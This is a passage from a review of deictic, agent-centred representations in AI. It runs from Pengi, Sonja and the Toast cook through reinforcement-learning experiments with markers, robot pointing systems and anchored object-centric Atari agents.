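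The adviser can leave much out of an instruction because whoever follows it can see the scene, as with Agre and Chapman's directions to the subway. "The amulet" works like the-bee-I-am-chasing, except that a person can supply part of the description while the program is running. Sonja can also reject an instruction that makes no sense in the current situation.

This depends on the adviser and the program seeing the scene the same way, which is partly why Chapman modelled Sonja's visual search on human vision. The advice in his example also only selects among things Sonja can already do. An adviser can say "Use a knife" without explaining what knives are for, because Chapman built their uses into the program.

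### A cook who remembers nothing

Agre and Horswill argued that such simple machinery is so often enough because people keep their surroundings in order, which saves them from having to work things out later. They used "lifeworld" to mean an environment described in terms of the customary ways of doing things in it.

One of Agre and Horswill's examples is a hospital. Nobody can see whether an object is sterile, so the staff keep clean tongue depressors in paper wrappers and put used ones in the bin. A nurse can then tell from where a tongue depressor is whether it is clean. Another example is the-flashlight-I-keep-in-the-car. Its owner always puts it back and replaces the batteries, and so doesn't have to plan for a breakdown in the dark before every trip.

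They tested the idea with Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook. On every tick, Toast chooses some food it is already preparing and looks up the action that will take the food to its next stage. If the action needs a tool that is dirty, Toast cleans the tool first. It stores no plan, no model of the kitchen and no record of what it was doing.

In one run, Toast had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and clean up afterwards. It put butter in a pan, put bread in the toaster while the butter melted, and set out the cutlery while the bread toasted. It turned off the last burner on tick 102. Toast was only doing the next thing that needed doing to whatever was ready, though the result looks like careful scheduling.

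Agre and Horswill proved that methods of this kind work, given certain facts about the kitchen. One is that each ingredient goes through a single series of stages. An egg, for example, goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, and then to burnt if the cook keeps heating it. Another is that the cook can always clean a tool without affecting anything else. With only one egg, the cook never has to choose what to do next, because each stage allows only one action.

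With several eggs, the cook has to stick to one long enough to finish it. Agre and Horswill showed that this doesn't require memory if the cook always works on the leftmost egg that it can still cook. Suppose there are three eggs, and from left to right the first is cooked, the second is fresh and the third is broken. The cook ignores the first and works on the second, which it breaks, beats and heats. Halfway through, the second egg is still the leftmost unfinished one, so the cook can find it again just by looking.

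The proof shows that the cook never abandons an egg before it is cooked. The cook always works on the leftmost unfinished egg, so it would switch only if that egg were cooked or an egg further left became unfinished. In the first case the cook has succeeded, and the second can't happen because cooked eggs stay cooked. A cook who had an endless supply of eggs and picked any unfinished one might keep breaking eggs forever without cooking any.

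The proof also assumes that nobody adds eggs. If a helper kept putting new eggs on the left, the cook would keep switching to them. Another version of Toast avoids this by keeping idle eggs in the refrigerator and working only on those on the counter or in the pan. The counter then serves as a memory, as Herbert's hand did, provided that everyone in the kitchen follows this arrangement.

A second result is that Toast will finish two dishes cooked at once if they share no ingredients or tools and it always returns to each one eventually. But the result sets no limit on how long a dish may be left, and an egg in a hot pan can't be left for long. The proofs assume that the cook can always leave things as they are, which Agre and Horswill acknowledge "is not a trivial assumption".

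They don't claim that anyone could live entirely this way. In their view, people do think, but against a background orderly enough for most decisions to be easy. They also admit that people often use things in ways their theory doesn't cover, such as prising off a lid with the handle of a spoon.

### When looking isn't enough

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, stated the conditions under which an agent can rely on what it sees instead of a world model. What it sees must be enough to choose an action, and that action must not cause irreversible harm later. A jigsaw puzzle meets these conditions because correctly placing one piece never prevents the player from placing another. Blockhead's table and Toast's kitchen meet them too, so Kirsh largely agrees with Agre and Horswill about when simple machinery works, but they disagree about how much of life meets these conditions.

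Brooks was Kirsh's main opponent, and Kirsh took him to be saying that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh replied with a list of activities that perception can't settle alone:

- predicting what other people will do;
- preparing for things that are out of sight or in the future;
- following recipes or advice that somebody has written from no particular point of view;
- solving problems, such as how much paper it will take to wrap a parcel;
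- creative activities, such as conversation or music.

Many ordinary tasks require both acting on what is in view and reasoning beforehand. A person making tea can pour and stir by eye, but first has to work out how many guests there are and whether there are enough cups.

Kirsh argued that such activities call for concepts. To have the concept of red, for example, an agent must be able to recognise what red things have in common and consider whether something else might be red too. Concepts also let an agent use news about things it can't see. If someone hears that a friend has broken his legs, she expects to see him on crutches and can recognise him from a distance. To do this, she needs a lasting record of that particular friend that she can update with the news. The representation the-person-in-front-of-me can't serve as that record, because it refers to whoever is there.

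Sonja is a partial answer to this objection, since it takes advice without a database of named objects. But Chapman's two instructions are about things already on the screen, and the adviser sees them from the same point of view as Sonja. Toto could head for a landmark beyond the range of its sensors, but only because it had a map. None of these programs could use the news about the friend.

Agre and Horswill thought activities with many interacting parts were rare, while Kirsh thought people spend most of their lives managing choices that their surroundings only partly determine. Neither side measured how common such situations are, but Vera and Simon cite one relevant observation. The psychologist Jill Larkin recorded 100 errors that people made when brewing coffee, and 70 occurred because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full. This supports Agre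 and Horswill's view that people rely on what they can see instead of keeping track in their heads, but it also shows that doing so leads to errors when the relevant fact is hidden.

One remedy is to combine planning with a reactive system, as in Navlab, an experimental self-driving vehicle that Vera and Simon describe. In one version, a neural network trained on a human's driving kept the vehicle on the road. The network could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so a separate component with a map took over for such decisions. The vehicle reached its destinations on real roads. This is evidence against Chapman's view in 1989 that the two approaches are "useless" even together, because planning takes too much computation and reactive systems don't look far enough ahead.

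### Is the saving due to avoiding symbols?

Vera and Simon called Pengi and Brooks's robots symbol systems, and also argued that where these systems do avoid representation and planning, they are unlikely to extend to complex tasks. They drew some support from people solving the Tower of Hanoi. Beginners often look at the pegs and deal with whichever disk is in the way. With practice, they tend to plan how to move whole stacks and remember the plan. So skill can bring more internal planning, at least in a puzzle where only the player moves the disks. If somebody secretly moved a disk, a program that relied on such a plan without looking would be in what Vera and Simon call "deep and incurable trouble".

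Agre replied to them in the same journal issue with *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993). His later work with Horswill contains another answer, which is that people seem to do little work to keep their representations accurate. Agre and Horswill cite experiments by Dana Ballard and colleagues in which subjects preferred to look at a scene again rather than memorise it. Subjects didn't even notice when the experimenters changed the scene during an eye movement.

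This is a better reply than denying that markers are symbols, because it concerns how much a program has to keep up to date, whether or not its parts are called symbols. But Vera and Simon's Tower of Hanoi program also has little to keep up to date. The saving therefore comes from storing little and looking often, which a designer can do with or without symbols.

### What the designer settles in advance

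Chapman named what he considered the best criticisms of Pengi. It works in only one domain, it doesn't improve with practice, and it can't detect some kinds of novelty, such as a second penguin on the board. He answered that these were limitations of Pengi and not of the research behind it, and that a program that learned new skills from practice might overcome all three. He and Agre had designed Pengi's architecture with learning in mind, but Pengi never learned anything, and later experiments showed that learning with deictic representations has its own drawbacks.

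The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose interpretation of Heidegger had influenced Agre, objected that Agre and Chapman had fixed in advance what would be relevant to Pengi. Pengi can treat an ice cube as something to kick or as something in the way because they built tests for those roles, but it can't discover that an ice cube is relevant for a reason they didn't think of.

Ginsberg made a similar point with an example borrowed from Schoppers, in which a baby keeps moving the blocks that somebody is trying to stack. The person might carry both blocks at once, or shut the baby in the bathroom. Scolding the baby is another option, but whether to do it depends partly on whose baby it is, and a designer thinking about blocks would be unlikely to include a test for that.

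Masís (2014) goes further in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, arguing that human existence is open-ended in a way no program can capture. Agre had hoped to program what Heidegger called readiness-to-hand, the way a familiar tool goes unnoticed while someone uses it, and Masís argues that the open-endedness of human existence makes this impossible. Pengi's limitations can't establish such a general claim, because the small number of routines its designers gave it can explain them.

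Dreyfus's narrower objection holds for Pengi, and mostly for Sonja. Sonja discovers by looking that a knife is relevant to the demon, but it looks only for the uses that Chapman listed. But the objection is no reason to prefer a world model. A planner's programmer also decides in advance that the world consists of blocks, that ON and LABEL-OF matter, and that babies don't. In both cases a person chose the distinctions, and the obvious alternative is to let the program learn them.

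## Can a system learn with pointers instead of names?

A program can learn to use pointers, but learning where to put them has proved difficult. Agre and Chapman decided in advance when each of Pengi's markers should move. A learning program has to learn this by trial and error, and until it does, its markers may be on the wrong things, leaving it without the information it needs.

### A robot that learns where to look

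Around 1990, Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard made the first attempt to combine deictic representation with reinforcement learning. Their paper *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991) describes a simulated robot that gets a reward of 5,000 for picking up the one green block in a pile of four. It can only pick up a block with nothing on top, so it may first have to clear away up to three others. If it hasn't succeeded after 30 actions, a new pile replaces the old one.

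The robot has two markers. The action marker determines which block the hand picks up and where it puts a block down, while the robot uses the attention marker only to gather information. For each marker, the robot receives the colour of the marked block, the number of blocks above it and a few other simple facts. Its whole input is 20 bits, however many blocks are in the pile. Only two of its 14 actions move blocks, and the other 12 move markers, for example to a green block or to the top of a stack.

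The robot therefore has to learn where to look as well as what to do. Whitehead and Ballard point out that it can't learn the task unless its markers are on the relevant blocks, but it can't tell which blocks are relevant until it has learned something about the task.

### Two situations that look the same

*Exploring Deictic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Finney, 2003) gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose an agent with one marker has the same task and is looking at a red block. If the red block is on top of the green one, the agent should pick up the red block. If the agent has already moved the red block to the table, it should look for the green block. Its input is the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only the current input will get one of them wrong.

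Whitehead and Ballard named this problem perceptual aliasing, and used the term for any case in which different situations look the same to the agent. They showed that aliasing can do harm even when the same action is right in both situations. In their example, an agent moves left or right along a row of positions numbered 0 to 7 and gets a reward of 5,000 for reaching position 7. It should always go right. With a discount factor of 0.8, a position d steps from the goal is worth 5,000 × 0.8^(d−1), so position 2 is worth 2,048 and position 5 is worth 4,000.

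Now suppose that positions 2 and 5 look the same. The agent can keep only one estimate, v, for both. Going right from position 5 leads to position 6, which is worth 5,000. Going right from position 2 leads to position 3, which is two steps before position 5 and so gets an estimate of 0.8²v. If the agent visits positions 2 and 5 equally often, v settles at the average:

v = ½ (0.8 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 0.8²v) ≈ 2,688

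At position 3, the agent compares its two neighbours. Position 4, on the right, has an estimate of 0.8v, or about 2,151. Position 2, on the left, looks like position 5 and so has the same estimate, 2,688. The agent therefore learns to turn left, away from the goal. Once it stops reaching position 5, the shared estimate falls and the agent starts going right again, which raises the estimate. Whitehead and Ballard found that an agent in this situation switches between policies and never settles on one.

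### Avoiding ambiguous views, or remembering

Whitehead and Ballard's solution, the Lion algorithm, teaches the robot to ignore ambiguous views. Before each action with the hand or the action marker, the robot moves its attention marker four times, which gives it up to five views of the same pile. It has an estimate for every action in every view, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The view with that estimate is called the "lion" because it gets the lion's share of the credit or blame for what happens next. If the estimate proves too high, the robot resets it to zero. Otherwise, the robot adjusts it in the usual way.

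This works because the robot's estimate for an ambiguous view averages over several situations. Eventually the average is too high for the robot's actual situation, and the robot discards it. For example, if the attention marker is on a blue block, the view may be the same whether the green block has one block on it or three. If the marker is on the green block, the robot receives the number of blocks above it, so the estimate can settle at the right value. The robot therefore learns to look at the green block.

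After 1,000 piles, the robot failed less than 5% of the time. It averaged just under 12 actions per pile, about 25% more than the best possible. It learned to deal with uncovered green blocks first and then with progressively deeper ones. When Whitehead and Ballard added up to 20 irrelevant blocks, it did only slightly worse, so a learning program had achieved the advantage expected of deictic representation.

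However, the algorithm requires a world without chance. If a stack toppled just once, a good estimate would turn out too high, and the robot would reset it to zero, then do the same to the estimates for the steps leading up to it. The algorithm also requires every situation to have at least one unambiguous view. Whitehead and Ballard say that their system couldn't learn to spell "fruitcake" with four markers, because four markers can confirm at most four of the nine letters. Chapman had shown that a hand-built system could do it. Their system also couldn't learn to drive a bus, because a driver who hears the bell has to remember it until the next stop. Finney adds that in many tasks an agent may have to pass through an ambiguous view to reach its goal.

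Andrew McCallum gave his agent a short history of what it had seen and done. If the agent has just moved its marker up from a green block and now sees a red one, the red block must be on top of the green one. If it was looking at the table and has just put a block down, the red block it now sees is the one it put there. With this history, the agent needed only one marker. But *Learning with Deictic Representation* (Finney, Gardiol and colleagues, 2002) reports that a teacher chose some of the agent's actions during training, so McCallum's result doesn't show that the agent could have learned the task through its own exploration.

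### Pointers against names

Whitehead, Ballard and McCallum had all designed learning methods for agents with pointers. Finney and colleagues asked whether pointers would help ordinary reinforcement learning, without a teacher or actions tailored to the task. They kept the task of picking up a green block and used two small worlds. In one, a red block sits on the green block, on a table three blocks wide. The other adds a blue block that is irrelevant to the task.

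They compared an agent that names every block with two deictic agents. Each deictic agent has a main marker, called the focus, and a second marker that can record a place. It can move the focus one block in any direction or to a block of a given colour. It can also move either marker to the other's position, pick up the block under the focus, or put down the block it is holding.

| | Named | Focused deictic | Wide deictic |
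|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | The colour and position of every block, and the name of the block under it | Facts about the block under the focus | Facts about the blocks under both markers |
| Possible observations without the blue block | About 10 billion | 512 | 4,096 |
| Possible observations with the blue block | About 3 trillion | 512 | 4,096 |
| Underlying situations without the blue block | 5,760 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
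| Underlying situations with the blue block | 172,800 | 8,640 | 8,640 |

The focused agent has 512 possible observations. The block under the focus has one of four colours and is either in the hand or not. For each of the block's four sides, one bit records whether the second marker is there, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Two more bits record whether the hand is full and whether the trial has started, so the total is 4 × 2 × 16 × 2 × 2 = 512.

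The count of billions of named observations exaggerates the advantage of pointers, because most of those observations are impossible, such as two blocks each resting on the other. The table also shows a disadvantage of pointers. Adding the blue block raises the number of underlying situations for the focused agent from 1,200 to 8,640, but the agent still has only 512 observations, so each must cover at least 17 situations on average instead of two or three.

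Finney and colleagues expected the deictic agents to overtake the named one as the number of blocks grew. They first used a neural network to estimate each action's value, and gave the deictic agents a short history as well as the current observation. The named agent learned best in the first world, and its lead grew when they added the blue block. In longer runs without the blue block, Finney found that every deictic agent reached a good policy at some point but didn't keep it.

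Finney and colleagues then tried a method that ignores irrelevant facts by building a decision tree. The tree starts by treating all situations alike and adds a distinction whenever the rewards differ enough. It might first learn that picking up always fails when the hand is full, then that picking up brings the most reward when the focus is on a green block. Later, it can add distinctions about earlier actions and observations. They report that the deictic agents learned faster with this method than any agent had with a neural network, though they write in their longer report that trees were slower once the blue block was present. The deictic agents still never did as well as the named agent had with a neural network, though the named agent learned almost nothing with a tree.

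The trees kept growing until they reached a limit of about 10,000 nodes. One reason is that many histories can lead to the same situation. An agent may look at the green block and then up, or look down first and then up twice, and end in the same place. The tree can treat these as different cases and learn a different policy for each. This leads to what Finney and colleagues call an "arms race", in which the tree needs more distinctions to predict the rewards of the new policies, and those distinctions allow still more complicated policies.

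### Losing the place

To find out why the deictic agents learned so badly, Finney and colleagues measured how long an agent acting at random took to reach the goal, averaged over 10,000 trials. As they added up to twelve blue blocks, this time rose far more steeply for the deictic agent than for the named one. The deictic agent's longer solution didn't explain the difference, since giving the named agent a longer task had a much smaller effect. Its larger set of actions didn't explain it either, since removing two of them hardly helped.

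The trouble came from the focus. Suppose the agent looks at the green block and then moves the focus up to the red one. The focus is now on the-block-covering-the-green-block, which is where the agent should pick up. But the agent observes only that there is a red block at the focus, not where the focus is, and has to work out the rest from its earlier actions. If it then explores by looking at the table and moves the focus back to a red block, it loses the information that only the focus's position held, because its last few actions would be the same whether that red block was on the green one or on the table.

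Finney gives the shortest solution for a deictic agent:

| Action | What the agent must remember |
|---|---|
| Look at red | |
| Pick up | That the red block is still on the green one |
| Move the focus to one side | |
| Put down | |
| Look at green | |
| Pick up | That it has already cleared the green block |

During training, the agent takes a random action one time in ten, so its chance of getting through these six actions without one is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The named agent's solution takes four actions, so its chance is 66%. More importantly, the named agent can recover from a random action because it still observes where every block is.

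A longer deictic policy is safer. The agent looks at the green block and then tries to look up. If it sees a red block, it has to clear that block away. If it still sees green, nothing is on top, because the focus can't move above the top of a stack. This policy works even if somebody puts the red block back on the green one, but it takes two more actions, and the agent has to learn to look up before it picks anything up.

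Finney and colleagues tried to build by hand a tree that could solve the problem. They concluded that however long the agent's history is, some sequences of actions leave it unable to tell the two red-block situations apart. The agent can always look again, as it does under the safer policy, but learning is still difficult because a history is only useful if the agent has been looking in sensible places, which it won't do until it has learned a reasonable policy.

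Pengi's circuit doesn't observe the positions of its markers either, but it never moves one at random to see what happens.

### A more forgiving pick-up

Finney and colleagues then changed the pick-up action. It had worked only if the focus was on the top block of a stack, but the new version picked up the top block if the focus was on any block in the stack. They also removed the two actions that bring one marker to the other, although removing these alone had made little difference.

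With the new actions, the random deictic agent's time to reach the goal grew at about the same rate as the named agent's. In the learning experiments, the deictic agents did about as well as the named agent without the blue block and learned slightly faster with it. They could now use a simple policy that needs no memory:

- If the hand is empty, look at the green block and pick up whatever is on top of its stack.
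- If the hand is full, look at the table and put the block down.

None of the agents generally learned the best possible policy, but the deictic deficit had gone.

Finney and colleagues had wanted a set of actions that an agent could use for any task with blocks, but they had now tailored it to this one. The agent no longer needed to learn how to find the top of a stack, because the designers had built that into the action. Whitehead and Ballard had similarly given their robot an action that moved a marker straight to the top. Without the two marker actions, the agent also had no way to keep its place, which it might need to do when comparing or copying stacks. Finney and colleagues found it "unsatisfying" that they had to reduce the agent's dependence on the focus, since the focus was what had made the representation attractive.

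Finney and colleagues' results are good evidence that an agent has trouble learning with a pointer that it moves itself but whose position it can't observe. They are weaker evidence that names are better, because the learning experiments used worlds with only one or two removable blocks besides the green one, where naming everything is still manageable. Finney and colleagues concluded that neither approach was likely to succeed in the long run. They proposed that an agent should learn a model of how the world changes, using deictic expressions to refer to objects.

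### Pointers inside a model

Leslie Kaelbling, one of Finney's co-authors, later worked on a proposal of this kind. *Learning sparse relational transition models* (Xia, Wang and Kaelbling, 2018) describes a program that learns to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes stacks of objects on a crowded table. Each rule refers to the relevant objects by their relation to the push, as in "the object on top of the object I am pushing", and a neural network predicts how they will move. The program needed less training data than one that learned a single model of the whole table, because it could leave out everything the push didn't affect.

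In *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Marom and Rosman (2018) also used deictic references to predict the effects of actions. They tested their framework on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and Taxi, in which a taxi carries a passenger across a grid.

In Sokoban, a rule can make wrong predictions if it doesn't specify which box each condition refers to. Suppose the player is just to the left of box A, which has free floor on its right, while box B, across the room, has a wall on its right. A rule might say that a push to the right fails if the player is to the left of a box and a box has a wall on its right. Both conditions are true here, but of different boxes, so the rule wrongly predicts that box A won't move. A deictic rule describes everything relative to the box whose movement it predicts: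 if the player is just to the left of this box and the square on its right is free, a push to the right moves it one square. The same rule applies to every box, including those in a larger warehouse.

Marom and Rosman showed that the rules their program learned in one task could predict the effects of actions in another without further training. They also proved a limit on how much experience the program needs to learn them. The program transfers its knowledge of how the world changes, but it still has to work out which boxes to push to solve the new puzzle. Their use of "deictic" is broader than Agre's, because a rule describes things relative to whichever object it is about, which need not be the agent. In the Sokoban rule, "me" is a box and the agent is just another object nearby.

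### Describing an action by its surroundings

*Deictic Image Mapping* (Platt, Kohler and Gualtieri, 2018) uses a pointer to choose robot actions directly. The robot sees the table from above, picks a place to move its hand to, and then opens or closes its gripper. An ordinary learning program treats each place as a separate action, so what it learns about putting a block down in one corner helps it little in the opposite corner. Platt and colleagues instead represent each action by a small picture of the scene around its target, rotated to match the angle of the hand.

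In the simplest example, the robot has to pick up one of two disks on a grid and put it next to the other. Suppose it is holding a disk and considering the square just to the left of the other disk. The picture for this action shows an empty square in the middle with a disk on its right. The picture looks the same wherever the disks are on the grid, so the robot needs to learn only once that putting a disk down there is good. On a five-by-five grid, it learned considerably faster than a standard program.

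In a harder test, the robot had to line up two blocks. It could pick up or put down a block at any of 841 positions and 16 angles, for a total of 26,912 actions. Platt and colleagues trained it on eight increasingly difficult versions of the task, and it learned them all. They stopped training the standard program after the fourth version, when it was earning almost no reward.

Programs trained in simulation also ran on a real robot arm. The arm stacked three cubes in 90% of 50 trials and four cubes in 84%. In another 50 trials, it dropped a cube into a mug 94% of the time, although none of the mugs had appeared in training.

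This design avoids the problem that Finney and colleagues found. On every step, the robot considers pictures of many possible targets and chooses the best, so it has no focus to lose. An exploratory action may move the wrong block, but it can't hide the rest of the table. The design reduces the amount of learning needed but requires more computation, since the robot may have to evaluate thousands of pictures before each move.

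Platt and colleagues also proved that a policy that is optimal for the pictures is optimal for the original task, under two conditions. The picture must contain everything in the scene that affects what the gripper does next, and the reward must depend only on the actions' pictures and the state of the gripper. Different scenes can then look the same without harm. But if something outside the picture matters, such as an instruction card at the far end of the table, the robot may confuse situations that call for different actions. Platt and colleagues suggested adding a blurrier view of the wider scene but had not tried it.

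### When a person supplies the pointer

Recent robot systems often have a person do the pointing. Many use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model may have trouble identifying "the third bowl from the left", particularly if the bowls look alike. *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) lets the user click on the bowl instead.

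The user clicks on an object in the robot's camera image on a tablet. A separate program finds the object's outline and updates it about 30 times a second to track the object. The outline does the same job as one of Pengi's markers, but it works in real camera images and a person chooses the object. The user can combine the click with words, as in "put the block into this bowl", or click without words. Clicks can also assign roles, with one marking the object to move and another marking its destination.

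Yanagida and colleagues trained one policy to accept words, clicks or both, and compared it with a policy trained only on words. These are some of their results with a real robot arm, as numbers of successful trials:

| Task | Trials | Words only (trained only on words) | Words only | Words and clicks | Clicks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block, with instructions like those in training | 24 | 17 | 7 | 12 | 11 |
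| Pick up a block, with familiar words in new combinations | 16 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Put a block into a bowl counted from the left, after training that counted only from the right | 15 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Put away a toy of a kind not in training | 12 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

Clicks helped most when the words or objects were new. There were few trials, but the differences in the last two rows are large. But for familiar instructions about blocks, the policy trained only on words did best, and learning to use clicks made the other policy worse at following words alone.

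The robot may also ignore a correct pointer. When picking up blocks, it tended to go for whichever one looked large in its wrist camera, even if the user had clicked on another. Yanagida and colleagues also tested the policy in simulation with eight identical bowls. It often picked up the wrong bowl with most of their ways of showing it the outline. Drawing a red box around the right bowl worked better, but only if they had trained the model first on words and then on words and clicks together.

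Yanagida and colleagues cite other systems from 2025 and 2026 that get the pointer from a person's gaze, a pointing hand or a box drawn on a screen. In all of these, the person decides what deserves attention, which was the hardest part for Finney's agents. But the person has to be present, and pointing is clumsier than speech for instructions such as "any vegetable" or "all the red blocks", because a click picks out one particular thing.

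## Why does an agent-centred view help trained agents generalise, and when does it not?

An agent-centred view helps when the right action depends on where things are relative to the agent, because what it learns in one place then works everywhere. It helps less, or does harm, when the right action depends on the place itself or on how two other things are related to each other. Finney's agents had a different problem, because they received information only about what was under their markers. An agent-centred view can instead include every object in the scene and change only the coordinates.

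### Subtracting the anchor

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested this change on programs that learn video games from a list of objects. The list gives each object's type, position and velocity, and designers usually measure positions from a corner of the screen. Derstroff and colleagues choose one object as the anchor and measure everything from that. If object i has position pᵢ and velocity vᵢ, and the anchor has position pₐ and velocity vₐ, the agent receives

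R(pᵢ − pₐ) and R(vᵢ − vₐ)

R rotates the scene so that the anchor always faces the same way. In the Atari games they used, the anchor has no heading, so R does nothing and only the subtraction remains. The anchor stays on the list, with a position and velocity of zero.

In the game Asterix, the player moves a character between platforms to collect things such as cauldrons. With positions written as (row, column), two scenes might look like this:

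| | Asterix | Cauldron | Cauldron relative to Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scene | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Second scene | (3, 4) | (3, 9) | (0, 5) |

The subtraction gives the agent the same input both times, as with the penguin and the bee in Pengo. An agent that receives screen coordinates has to learn to go right separately in each case, unless it learns to do the subtraction itself.

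This holds however far the scene moves. Shifting everything by an amount b adds b to every position, and the subtraction removes it again:

(pᵢ + b) − (pₐ + b) = pᵢ − pₐ

A shift doesn't affect velocities, so the whole input stays the same, and so does the policy's response. Derstroff and colleagues prove that the same holds for rotations, because rotating the scene also rotates the anchor's heading, and R undoes both rotations. If the agent's actions are compass directions, though, the program has to rotate the chosen action back before carrying it out.

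The agent can still work out the distance and direction between any two objects by subtracting one anchored position from the other. It can't work out the anchor's own position on the screen unless the list includes a fixed object, such as a goal.

### What the change did to the scores

Derstroff and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on 13 Atari games: a transformer, which can compare every object in its input list with every other, and a simpler network that requires each object to be in a fixed slot. They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1, then averaged the middle half of the results so that extreme scores wouldn't dominate.

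They then tested the trained agents on altered games, such as Freeway with all the cars stopped, and on games with the whole picture shifted. They also built a game called Tag, in which the player has 500 steps to catch a moving target as often as possible among five distractors.

| | Screen coordinates | Anchored on the player |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer: score on 13 games | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Simpler network: score on 13 games | 0.62 | 0.77 |
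| Transformer: loss on altered games | 30% | 4% |
| Simpler network: loss on altered games | 62% | 7% |
| Transformer: loss on shifted games | 50% | 1% |
| Simpler network: loss on shifted games | 44% | 5% |
| Transformer: catches in Tag | 1.8 | 22.4 |
| Simpler network: catches in Tag | 5.6 | 21.6 |

A program that learned from the raw picture scored 0.69 on the 13 games. It lost 7% on the altered games but 88% on the shifted ones. The anchored agents' small losses on the shifted games are due to chance, because shifting a game doesn't change their input.

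The transformer gained much more than the simpler network, mainly because of a few games. Its average score in Asterix rose from about 10,800 to 213,500. Its score in Pong fell from 18 to 13, and Derstroff and colleagues suggest that Pong may be harder without absolute positions. But the simpler network scored 18 with either kind of coordinates, so the lack of absolute positions can't be the whole explanation.

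The proof about shifting doesn't cover the altered games. In one version of Pong, for example, the opponent is invisible, but nothing is shifted. The transformer with screen coordinates dropped from 18 to −20 in that version, close to the worst possible score, while the anchored one still scored 14. Derstroff and colleagues don't explain why anchoring protects an agent against this kind of change.

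Anchoring did not keep scores from falling in a new maze. On the second level of Ms. Pac-Man, the anchored transformer's score fell from 2,449 to 214, and the simpler network's from 3,643 to 241. The new maze has a different layout, not just a different position, so a move that was right beside a particular pellet or ghost may now lead into a wall. The overall loss of 4% does not reflect this failure because it averages only the middle half of the results.

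### The anchor has to matter to the decision

In Tag, Derstroff and colleagues also trained agents with the target, a distractor or one of the arena's two stationary landmarks as the anchor.

| Anchor | Catches by the transformer | Catches by the simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| None (arena coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

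The proof holds for any anchor, so anchoring on a landmark protects an agent against a shift of the whole scene as well as anchoring on the player does. Yet the landmark-anchored agent caught hardly anything. Because a landmark never moves, subtracting its position only moves the origin from one fixed point to another. The agent still has to combine its own position and heading with the target's position to work out which way to steer. With the player as the anchor, the target's entry on the list already gives that direction.

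The proof therefore explains why anchored agents cope with a shifted picture, but not why they learned to play so much better. They learned better because the subtraction had already computed the relation their decisions depended on. The target is a good anchor for the transformer for the same reason, as the player's entry then describes that relation with the target as the reference point. With a distractor as the anchor, the whole scene rotates whenever that irrelevant object turns.

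Derstroff and colleagues then trained agents to play simulated table football. Each side has eleven figures on four rods, with no single player to put at the centre, so they used the ball as the anchor. Of the 50,000 goals scored in its games against the same transformer with table coordinates, the anchored transformer conceded 73. Against a simpler network with table coordinates, it conceded 330. They tried no other anchor in this game, so the results show that the ball is a good anchor but not that it is the best one.

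In most games the agent's decisions are about its own body, but in table football they are about the ball. A view centred on the ball fits the functional half of Agre's idea, because the ball is at the centre because of its role in the game. It is not egocentric in the usual sense, since the agent's figures are just eleven of the moving objects on the list. An agent's body is often the best anchor simply because most actions start from it. When several bodies act on one object, that object may be a better anchor, and the agent can play well with nothing that represents itself at the centre of its view.

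In all these experiments a person chose the anchor, much as Agre and Chapman chose Pengi's entities. The program must also identify the anchor at every step. In a game with two identical players, it would have to determine which one to follow, a problem Pengi also had. Derstroff and colleagues read the objects' positions from the games' memory, so they haven't tested how well anchoring works when the anchor's position is estimated incorrectly from camera images. Such an error would also displace every other object.

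### A view that scrolls with the agent

An agent-centred view can also help an agent follow new instructions. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents to obey instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". The agents learned to pick up ten objects but practised putting only three of them on the bed. Hill and colleagues then told them to put the other seven there.

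They ran the task in a simulated 3D room, which the agent saw in first person, and on a nine-by-nine grid, which it saw from above. In one version of the grid, the view stayed fixed while the agent moved around in it. In another, the agent saw a five-by-five window that scrolled to keep the agent at the centre.

| View | Accuracy on trained instructions | Accuracy on new instructions |
|---|---|---|
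| Grid, fixed picture | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid, scrolling window | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 3D room, first person | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The scrolling window made the task harder to learn, yet it accounted for most of the difference between the grid and the 3D room.

Scrolling changed more than the agent's position in the picture, so Hill and colleagues tested two other explanations for its benefit. The results supported neither. Accuracy on new instructions was 0.64 with a scrolling window large enough to show the whole room at all times, about the same as with a small window that often hid the bed. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to come from having to remember where the bed was. With the fixed picture, an object the agent carried covered it up, but making the agent visible behind the object didn't help. Accuracy was 0.38 when the agent was visible and 0.42 when it was hidden.

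Hill and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the agent always being in the same place in the picture, which needn't be the centre. They don't fully explain why this helps, but it may let the agent learn the way to the bed separately from what it is carrying. In the fixed picture, a carried object can appear on any of 81 squares. In the scrolling picture, it is always in the middle, and the bed's distance and direction look the same whatever the object is.

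The evidence is weaker than for Derstroff's agents, because Hill and colleagues trained only five agents for each view and the agents' accuracy varied a lot. The true benefit could be well above or below 0.20. Even with the scrolling window, the agents got four in ten of the new instructions wrong.

### Judging what somebody else can see

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a task in which an egocentric view was a handicap. They adapted it from experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, in which low-ranking chimpanzees got more food when a dominant animal couldn't see some of it. In the simulated version, a subordinate agent shares a grid with a dominant one and a piece of food. The subordinate receives 1,000 points for eating the food when the dominant can't see it and loses 1,000 if the dominant can.

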